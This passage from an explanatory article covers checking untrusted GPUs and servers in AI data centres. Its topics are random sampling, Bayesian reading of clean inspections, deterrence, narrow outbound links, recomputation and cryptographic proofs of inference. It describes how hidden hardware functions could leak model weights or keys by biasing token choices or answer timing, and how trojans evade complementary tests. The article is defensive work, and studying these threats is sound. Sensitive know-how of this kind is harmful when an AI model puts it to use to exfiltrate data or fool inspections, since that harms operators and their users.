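Buying anonymously makes targeting harder. NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *SR-5*, suggests hiding what a system is for and using "blind or filtered buys". In The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015), Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said that fake delivery addresses would force interceptors to target every router. The attacker would then have to tamper with more units, which raises k in the formula and makes the tampering much easier to catch. Some customers drove to a distributor and collected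 their equipment themselves.

A company buying 100,000 GPUs can't stay anonymous, since the vendor has to know the customer to install and support them. But it can choose the sample after delivery, when the attacker can no longer change which units are clean without getting into the building. Two proposals for checking whether countries or companies obey AI rules also choose the sample after delivery. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors pick chips at random by their unique identifiers, often at short notice and at random times. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the inspector first confirms that the serial number matches the one requested, in case someone has swapped the chip.

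The operator is the suspect in those proposals, but an operator can use the same procedure to check its own suppliers. It should choose serial numbers with a random number generator, tell as few people as possible which ones it chose, and have each chosen GPU sign a fresh challenge before it goes to the laboratory. It should also sample spare parts separately, because an attacker could otherwise wait until the original delivery had passed and send the altered GPU as a replacement.

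Random assignment makes it harder to target someone with an altered unit that the sample misses. Flashbots proposes assigning chips to buyers at random, so that a manufacturer can't plant a trojan in the unit going to a particular customer. Within one fleet, an operator can assign jobs to machines at random, much as Apple prevents anyone from steering a particular user's request to a chosen server.

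Random assignment protects small jobs better than large ones. If 100 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000 have been altered, a job on eight random GPUs has about a 0.8 percent chance of using an altered one, while a training run on 10,000 random GPUs is almost certain to use at least one. Random assignment therefore protects one customer's data well but model weights poorly, because an AI company may load the same weights onto thousands of machines and a thief needs only one copy.

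### What to believe after a clean result

Bayes' rule, used earlier for undiscovered foundry trojans, also applies to a single fleet. If p is the probability before inspection that someone has altered the fleet, and c is the probability that the inspection would catch an altered fleet, a clean result lowers the probability of alteration from p to p(1 − c)/(1 − pc).

If 100 of 10,000 fleets are altered, p is 1 percent. An inspection that catches 95 percent of altered fleets misses five of them, and all 9,900 clean fleets pass. So five of the 9,905 fleets that pass, or 0.05 percent, are altered.

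Now suppose the inspection cannot detect half the kinds of alteration and catches 95 percent of the rest. Of the 100 altered fleets, it misses all 50 with undetectable alterations and, on average, 2.5 of the other 50. The probability that a fleet that passes is altered falls only to 0.53 percent, about ten times the risk that remains after the other inspection, even though both produce the same clean report.

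What a clean result shows depends just as much on how many GPUs an attacker would have altered. Suppose an operator inspects 300 GPUs from a fleet of 100,000, using a test that catches every alteration, and finds none. If the operator had estimated a 1 percent chance that someone had altered 1,000 GPUs, that chance falls to 0.05 percent. If the 1 percent estimate was for a single altered GPU, it falls only to 0.997 percent. Plant inspections have the same limitation. NAPPO guidance explains that sampling can't prove a pest is absent, but can show with a stated confidence that the level of infestation is below some figure.

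### Repeating a check that has a blind spot

Repeating the same inspection on a new sample can't reveal alterations that the inspection is unable to detect, so the two results aren't independent. If they were, a second clean result would lower the probability from 0.53 percent to 0.28 percent, and ten clean results would make it negligible.

| Clean results | If each were independent | If every inspection has the same blind half |
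|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53% | 0.53% |
| 2 | 0.28% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.0016% | 0.50% |

Repeating the same inspection reduces the chance that sampling misses every altered unit, but after two rounds that chance is so small that further rounds help little. For the half of alterations that the first inspection cannot detect, one round of a different inspection that caught 95 percent of them would lower the probability to 0.05 percent.

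Two checks are independent if one missing an alteration doesn't change the chance that the other will miss it. The operator can multiply their miss rates only if this condition holds. Using different equipment doesn't guarantee independence. Two laboratories with different microscopes will both miss a function in the original design if they compare the chip with the same layout file. Two firmware audits could miss the same alteration because both rely on the vendor's source code.

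*An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) gives a more worrying example, the A2 trojan, which can evade two kinds of test that usually complement each other. Power and timing measurements tend to find large triggers, while functional tests tend to find simple ones that test inputs easily activate. A complicated trigger usually needs a lot of circuitry, so the measurements can find it even if functional tests miss it. But the capacitor in A2 is both tiny and hard to activate by accident.

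An attacker who knows which checks an operator uses will look for alterations that all of them miss. It is therefore reasonable to assume that checks miss accidental faults independently of one another, but not deliberate alterations. The operator should list the kinds of deliberate alteration it is worried about and identify which check would catch each one, because adding checks doesn't help if none of them can detect a given kind.

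Measuring c is also better than guessing it. Flashbots suggests secretly including some chips that should fail, to catch inspectors who don't do the work. The same method would show what an honest inspector misses. Manufacturing altered GPUs for this would be extremely expensive, but an operator could have someone edit the layout files instead, as the red team did in the 2023 test.

### Where the 1 percent comes from

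The 1 percent is made up, because nobody has the data to calculate a real figure. Saad, Sanjab and colleagues (2017) also found no empirical data for *Hardware Trojan Detection Game*, which models a contest between a dishonest manufacturer and a buyer who tests its chips, so they used illustrative numbers.

In principle, past inspections could supply a prior. If laboratories had thoroughly inspected 300 unrelated server fleets and found nothing, an operator could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of similar fleets were altered in a way the inspections could detect. No such count is public. The public record suggests using different priors for different attacks, since it contains confirmed cases of people opening finished equipment but no confirmed foundry trojan in a server chip. The prior should also depend on the operator, so a company that a foreign intelligence service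 has already tried to hack should start with a higher prior than a university running climate models.

A laboratory can report a useful result without choosing a prior. When the prior p is small, a clean result multiplies it by about 1 − c. The laboratory can therefore report that a clean inspection cuts the risk of a particular attack to a twentieth, or only to about half, and customers can apply that factor to their own estimates. A customer whose estimate starts at 10 percent ends at 0.55 percent with the better inspection and 5.5 percent with the weaker one. An operator that would make the same decision across its plausible range of priors doesn't need to settle on an exact number.

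### Deterrence

Sampling can also discourage an attack, and this may need a much smaller sample. Suppose an attacker gains R if nobody notices and loses L if someone does. The attack pays on average only if (1 − c)R is greater than cL, so the operator needs a detection probability of at least

c = R / (R + L)

For example, if undetected tampering is worth $1 billion to a manufacturer and exposure would cost it $9 billion in lost business, a 10 percent chance of detection reduces the expected profit to zero. If 1,000 GPUs in a fleet of 100,000 were altered, the operator could reach that chance by inspecting 11 GPUs, worth about $600,000, instead of 300. This is probably the best argument for destroying a few GPUs to inspect them, even when the sample is too small to be reassuring by itself.

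Saad and colleagues studied a more complicated version, in which the manufacturer chooses among four trojans that do 1, 2, 4 or 12 units of damage and the buyer can test for only two kinds at a time. If caught, the manufacturer is fined, and the fine represents lost contracts and reputation as well as money. With rational players, a fine of about 3 units was enough to remove the manufacturer's average gain, even though the worst trojan does 12 units of damage. The buyer can achieve this by testing most often for the worst trojan and sometimes for the others.

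In another simulation, the buyer badly misjudged the odds and always included the worst trojan in its tests. The manufacturer switched to the two mildest trojans, and the buyer did much worse. The numbers are invented, and in the model a test for the right trojan never fails, but it is still sensible for an operator to check occasionally for attacks it considers less serious.

Learning from experience can also mislead a defender. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) describes a related game in which the defender first studies the attacker's habits, so the attacker hides them during that stage. An operator that stopped X-raying boards after several clean years could be misled in the same way.

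Sampling deters attackers only if they know about it, so the operator should publicise the programme but keep secret which units it selects. Attackers must also have something to lose. A foundry or GPU vendor has a lot to lose if customers can go elsewhere, but a buyer with no alternative supplier can't credibly threaten to leave. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using diverse suppliers where feasible, but acknowledge that the market may not offer them.

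A spy agency that tampers with parcels risks much less than the company whose brand is on the hardware, because that company suffers most of the commercial damage. Even when inspectors find something clearly wrong, they may not be able to tell who is responsible. Flashbots notes that microscope images of a destroyed chip are hard to tie to a particular unit, so a dishonest inspector could frame a manufacturer. A designer caught with an undocumented function can also claim it is a forgotten test mode.

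## Limiting what an unverified component can do

An operator that has made every check it can still has to run servers it can't fully verify. It can limit the damage by assuming that some component has a hidden function and restricting what that component can reach. The right precautions depend on the harm. Checking a GPU's outputs won't stop it from sending a model's weights to an outsider, because the outputs may all be correct. Neither output checks nor restricted access will help if the GPU shuts down.

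### Slowing down a leak

A model's weights are far larger than the text it writes, so an outbound link can be wide enough for the text but too narrow for the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 200 GB, or 1.6 trillion bits. One of a DGX B300's 800 Gb/s network cards could send all of it in two seconds. Through a gateway that passes only 1 Mb/s, sending it would take

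1.6 × 10¹² bits / 10⁶ bits per second = 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18.5 days

A link limited to 1 Mb/s can still carry about 30,000 tokens a second. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, about four characters each in English.) That would be enough for a text service, but too little for a video service or a training run spread over several sites.

The gateway has to be a separate machine, because a compromised network card could ignore a limit set on the card itself. It should record where traffic goes and block destinations and formats that the service doesn't need. The gateway also contains chips that the operator can't verify, but putting two gateways from different vendors in series would prevent leaks unless both failed.

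| Measure | Cost | What the operator still trusts | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, monitored outbound link | Slow transfers of large files; staff time to approve exceptions | The gateway | Data disguised as ordinary answers |
| Encryption between components | Some speed; internal traffic is harder to monitor | The chips at both ends, and whoever holds the keys | A leak by the chip at either end |
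| Memory access limits | Some speed, mainly in direct transfers between devices | The CPU, and the software that sets the limits | Misuse of memory that a device needs for its job |
| Separate management network | Extra switches and cables; slower remote repairs | The switches and the administrators' computers | A BMC that passes data through the main server |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between components, partly to protect model weights. An implant on the wiring would then intercept only encrypted data. But a GPU has to decrypt the weights to use them, so encrypting the links doesn't protect against a hidden function in the GPU. Encryption can also prevent the operator's own network monitors from reading the traffic unless they have the keys.

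Limits on which memory a component can access rely on the IOMMU, a circuit in the CPU. A strict IOMMU setting can block the DPU attack that Eclypsium demonstrated, but it may not cover data that a GPU and a network card exchange without going through the CPU. The operator can usually force that traffic through the CPU, although this slows down the transfers that large training runs depend on.

A separate management network keeps a compromised BMC from contacting the internet through its own port. None of these limits would have stopped the Ledger implant, which had its own mobile connection. An operator needs radio shielding in the data hall to block such a connection, or radio monitoring to detect it.

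### Leaks inside permitted traffic

A hidden function can also leak data in the traffic that the gateway must let through. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next token. A GPU that secretly influenced the choice could encode one bit in each token, and the text would still read normally. The attacker could collect the data by signing up as an ordinary customer.

At one bit per token, a 256-bit encryption key fits in an answer of about 200 words. The weights in the earlier example would need 1.6 trillion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, one customer would need about 500 years to receive them, but an attacker with 1,000 accounts would need about six months. Narrow links are therefore decent protection for weights but almost none for keys, so operators should keep keys out of the GPU wherever possible.

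A GPU could also encode data in the delays between its answers. The gateway can prevent this by releasing answers at fixed intervals, which makes the service slower.

Incoming traffic is also a problem, because a 16-byte trigger fits easily into a customer's prompt and a gateway can't filter out a trigger the operator doesn't know.

The operator can prevent most hidden communication through a GPU's text output by controlling the random numbers that services usually use to pick among likely tokens. If the operator generates and records those numbers, a clean chip given the same prompt and numbers should produce almost exactly the same text. Someone has to rerun the prompt on such a chip and compare the outputs. Rounding differences can still change which token is picked when two are nearly tied, which leaves a little room to hide data.

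### Recomputing a random share of the work

The same comparison can catch altered results. The operator saves each prompt, the random numbers used to answer it, and the answer. After the GPU has answered, a separate machine picks some requests at random, and a chip from another maker recomputes them. The choice has to stay unpredictable, as it does when sampling GPUs.

If the operator recomputes a share s of the requests and the GPU has altered m answers, the same sampling formula gives the chance of catching at least one:

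1 − (1 − s)^m

If the operator recomputes a random 1 percent of answers, it has a 95 percent chance of catching a GPU that alters 300 answers, but only a 1 percent chance of catching one that alters a single answer. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting widespread sabotage than one carefully chosen alteration. For high-stakes uses, such as writing code that will run on its own servers, the operator could recompute every answer.

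Recomputing 1 percent of the work on a second chip adds at most about 1 percent to the computing. It often adds less, because the second chip already has the whole answer and can process its tokens in parallel. Buying another vendor's hardware and maintaining a second version of the software costs more. The operator also has to trust the machine that picks the requests and compares the answers.

Some operators will have a second chip design for reasons other than verification. OpenAI revealed its own chip for running models, Jalapeño, in August 2026. OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, gave efficiency as the main reason for the chip in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript* (2026). Such a chip could also recompute some GPU outputs to check them.

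Comparing two chips won't reveal tampering if somebody has compromised both in the same way. Wahby, Howald and colleagues raise this objection to buying chips from two foundries in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016). They considered collusion a distinct possibility because so few foundries could make advanced chips.

### A fast chip that proves its answers to a slow one

Wahby and colleagues proposed an alternative that doesn't require a second fast chip. A government that trusts only a foundry with decades-old technology could have that foundry make a slow chip, the verifier, and have an untrusted modern foundry make a fast chip, the prover. The prover does the computation and proves to the verifier that the answer is right.

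1. Engineers write the computation as layers of additions and multiplications, using whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime number.
2. The prover sends the verifier its answer.
3. The verifier asks a random question about the last layer. The prover's reply turns the claim about that layer into a claim about the layer before it.
4. They repeat this, layer by layer, until the claim is about the original inputs. The verifier has those and can check the claim itself.

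A prover that lies about the answer has to keep lying to stay consistent, and it can't predict the random questions. For d layers of G operations each, y outputs and a prime p, the chance that a wrong answer gets through is less than

(log₂ y + 5d · log₂ G) / p

With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, 16,384 outputs and a prime of about 2⁶¹, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output is at most roughly 6 in 10 quadrillion. For d layers of G operations each, the verifier's work grows with d · log G instead of d · G, which is why a slow chip can keep up.

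Having the verifier check every answer is stronger than any inspection in one respect, because it works no matter who put a hidden function in the prover, how small it is or what triggers it. It also doesn't require a golden reference for the prover. But a correct answer doesn't show that the prover hasn't leaked the data, so Wahby and colleagues require the prover to be isolated from everything except the verifier. The operator still has to trust the verifier, its foundry and whoever assembles the two chips.

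### What the 2016 design costs

The team wrote complete designs for both chips, together called Zebra, but did not manufacture them. They estimated the resources the chips would use from simulations and published measurements, and compared this with doing the whole computation on a chip from the trusted foundry.

Zebra did better only when the prover's technology was more than a decade ahead of the verifier's and the computation involved tens of thousands of operations. With a 350 nm verifier and a 7 nm prover, it was two to three times better on large versions of a transform used in signal processing and cryptography. The older verifier chip used most of the energy. For a 1,024-point transform, its computations used about 2,700 microjoules, while the prover's used about 10.

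Even where Zebra did better in the 2016 comparison, it used orders of magnitude more resources than the modern chip would without a proof. The verifier also needs data that a trusted machine has computed in advance, which in this design arrives regularly on a hard drive. The comparison counted the resources needed to read that data but not to compute it. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) counts both.

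Zebra also needs computations that consist almost entirely of additions and multiplications. Neural networks come close, since most of their work is multiplying matrices.

### Checking a matrix multiplication

Checking a matrix product is much easier than computing it. Suppose an untrusted chip reports that A times B equals C. The verifier picks a random vector r and checks whether

(rᵀA)B = rᵀC

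This check is called Freivalds' algorithm. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing the product with the ordinary method takes 10¹² multiplications, while the check takes about 3 × 10⁸, or about 3,300 times fewer. If any number in C is wrong, the chance that the two sides still match is at most 1 in p, or about 1 in 2 billion with a 31-bit prime.

*Slalom* (2018) used Freivalds' algorithm to let a protected part of a processor offload neural-network work to a faster, untrusted processor in the same machine. But a language model writing one answer mostly multiplies a matrix by a single vector, and checking that product this way saves no work, because computing rᵀA takes as much work as the original multiplication.

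Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, solved this by encoding the matrices in advance with an error-correcting code. The code spreads a single wrong number over many positions, so the verifier can catch it by checking a few at random. The GPU does only its ordinary multiplications and sends the results to the verifier, which does the remaining, smaller steps itself.

With this method, a laptop without a separate graphics chip checked answers from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens a second, though it could not have run the model itself. Converting the model to whole numbers made it only 0.2 percent worse by a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

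This is probably the best published method for a suspicious operator, since it adds almost nothing to the GPU's work. The verifier has to be a reasonably modern computer with a fast link to the GPU, and the operator has to trust it completely. Checking is also slow by data-centre standards. If a server generates 10,000 tokens a second, checking them all would take roughly 700 to 1,400 laptops, so an operator would presumably check a random share.

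### Proofs that anyone can check later

Other systems take an approach closer to Zebra's, in which the GPU produces a proof that it can send afterwards. These systems have improved very quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, assuming every token needs its own proof. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU.

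The table includes figures from Merbaum and colleagues and from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the times aren't directly comparable.

| System | What it proves or checks | Reported cost to the untrusted side | Work for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | Seconds, for a 7-billion-parameter model |
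| Sable | 4,096 tokens, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds; 41 to 50 times the computation itself | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | One token after a 1,024-token prompt, 400 billion parameters | 58.8 seconds | About 21 seconds |
| Maverick | Each token as the model writes it, 400 billion parameters | Almost nothing | A laptop checks 7 to 15 tokens a second |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds; about 1,000 times the step itself | Not given |

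Sable's overhead is still high. Using it to prove a random 1 percent of requests would add 41 to 50 percent to the computing bill, while recomputing those requests on another manufacturer's chip would add about 1 percent. A proof is worth the extra cost mainly when the operator has no second chip it trusts.

Sable also requires the service to run a version of the model that computes with whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences. For one model, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's at only 86.3 percent of positions. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

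Weaker proofs can be much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the server commits to a record of every intermediate value, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only the values along one path through the network. Checking those values takes about 12 milliseconds. A single check would presumably miss a change outside that path, so the method is closer to sampling than to a full proof.

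Proving a training run is much further from practical. If the proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the run itself, proving a one-month run on the same machines would take more than 80 years.

### Surviving a shutdown

If a command or fault stops a service's GPUs, none of the measures above will keep it running. The main defence is to have other capacity that the same command or fault won't disable. An operator with 30 percent of its capacity on another vendor's chips would keep that 30 percent if every NVIDIA GPU shut down, provided its models already run on the other chips.

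The two kinds of server must not share another weak point. For example, both might use the same BMC firmware, and a BMC can cut a server's power whatever GPU is inside. So the operator still has to trust every part the two have in common.

Spares of the same model help with ordinary failures and with hidden functions that count running hours, because a GPU in storage accumulates none. They don't help if an attacker can send the shutdown command again once the spares are running. At $55,000 each, 10,000 spare Rubin GPUs would cost $550 million, a large expense for hardware that might have the same fault.

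Cheaper precautions include updating the firmware on a few servers first, leaving some on the previous version for a while, and keeping copies of the weights and training progress on separate storage. These measures protect against a bad update, but not against a function built into the chip.

### Two roots of trust

Mixing suppliers can also make attestation harder to fake. Apple does this on its Google Cloud servers by requiring two roots of trust. The system relies on Intel and NVIDIA security features and on the Titan chip, which Google Cloud uses to check the startup process and the hardware platform. InfoQ (2026) notes that an attacker who compromised only one of these vendors could not break the chain of trust.

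That holds only if no single party can compromise both roots. Suppose each vendor has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the other. The chance that both are compromised is then 0.01 percent. If there is also a 0.5 percent chance that a single party compromises both, the total rises to about 0.51 percent, roughly 50 times as high.

Apple's arrangement protects well against a stolen key or a dishonest employee at one company, but less well against a state. Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American companies, so one government could in theory pressure all three. A thief with access to the rack could also attack several chips at once.

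Requiring both signatures also makes a shutdown more likely, because the server goes out of service if either vendor revokes a certificate or either vendor's checking service fails. An operator that worries more about outages than leaks might reasonably accept one signature in an emergency. Even with two roots of trust, attestation can't detect hidden functions in the silicon.

### Chips designed for inspection

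All of these arrangements need at least one component that the operator can trust, such as a gateway, a verifier or a chip that holds keys. Several projects are trying to make chips that outsiders can inspect. One of the best known is OpenTitan, which its developers described in a talk at FOSDEM (2025), an open-source software conference, as an open-source root of trust.

OpenTitan publishes much of its design but, according to Flashbots, keeps the final layout closed. Foundries share their manufacturing process details only under secrecy agreements, which also cover layouts made with those details. The most advanced process with open details is SkyWater's 130 nm process. Making the same chip at 130 nm instead of 28 nm can cost 20 times as much, with power and speed 5 to 10 times worse.

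The Baochip-1x, the 22 nm chip whose memory Huang counted in infrared images, is a compromise. Its main processor runs at 350 MHz. Bunnie Studios' *Baochip-1x* explains that Huang added open processor cores to unused space on a chip that another company, Crossbar, was already making, so there was no need to pay for a separate set of masks.

The source code for every part that computes on data is public, but the internal data bus, the USB connection and the power circuits are closed. Huang compares these closed parts to wires because data should pass through them unchanged, though he admits that nobody can rule out a backdoor in them.

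Certification rules discourage openness. Huang explains that assessors give a security chip a lower score if public source code makes its flaws easier to find. Banks and governments want certified chips, so makers keep their designs secret.

In an article dated 26 November 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for separating fast hardware from verifiable hardware. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Warns Hardware Security Cannot Be Verified Without Open-Source Physical Chip Designs*, Buterin wants makers of security chips to publish the layout as well as the source code, because an inspector can't check a chip against source code alone. He suggests about 25 nm as a long-term goal for open manufacturing and expects specialist auditors, journalists and civil groups to do most of the inspecting.

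Nobody can run a large AI model on a chip like the Baochip, which has 2 MiB of working memory. One B300 GPU has 288 GB, about 137,000 times as much. Buterin accepts that chips made at 25 nm may not match the processors that demanding AI work needs.

The inspectable chip could hold the keys, choose which answers to recompute, or guard a 1 Mb/s outbound link while other hardware runs the model. Checking proofs is harder because one of Sable's proofs is about 135 MiB, roughly 67 times the Baochip's memory. Processors from the 22 nm generation ran ordinary servers in the early 2010s, so an open chip of that class with enough external memory could presumably check such a proof in minutes, but nobody sells one yet. The operator would still have to trust the inspectors and any closed blocks in the chip.

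### Verification between rival states

Researchers who study AI treaties have a similar problem, except that the suspect is the operator. If two rival states agreed to limit how they train AI models, each would want to check the other's data centres. But the host state controls the servers and may have altered them, and it also wants to keep its models and data secret.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches, which it calls layers. Only one depends on the AI chip itself.

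| Layer | Relies on the GPU? | What the inspector trusts | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Yes | The chip's designer and manufacturer | May require replacing insecure chips |
| Network taps | No | Taps that both sides have examined | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | No | The sensors, and usually a small computing cluster that both sides guard | Building and installing all of this |
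| Whistleblowers | No | Employees willing to report violations | Depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews | No | The interviewers' ability to detect lies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | No | Each state's own agencies | Hard for anyone else to confirm |

A network tap copies the data that passes between AI chips so that inspectors can compare it with the work the host declared. In the sensor approach, the jointly guarded cluster repeats parts of the declared work to check whether the results match. Power readings then help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the data centre did.

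Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research is done, but whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with relatively little preparation.

O'Gara and colleagues focus on features inside the hardware. One proposal is a chip that works only while it has a valid licence. Such a chip might help enforce a treaty, but for an operator worried about shutdowns it would be a documented kill switch.

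An operator could use the taps and the small trusted cluster to monitor hardware from its own suppliers. The power meters are less useful for this. Baker and colleagues are trying to detect the use of thousands of AI chips for months, whereas an implant's power use can be smaller than the normal variation in a single server's.
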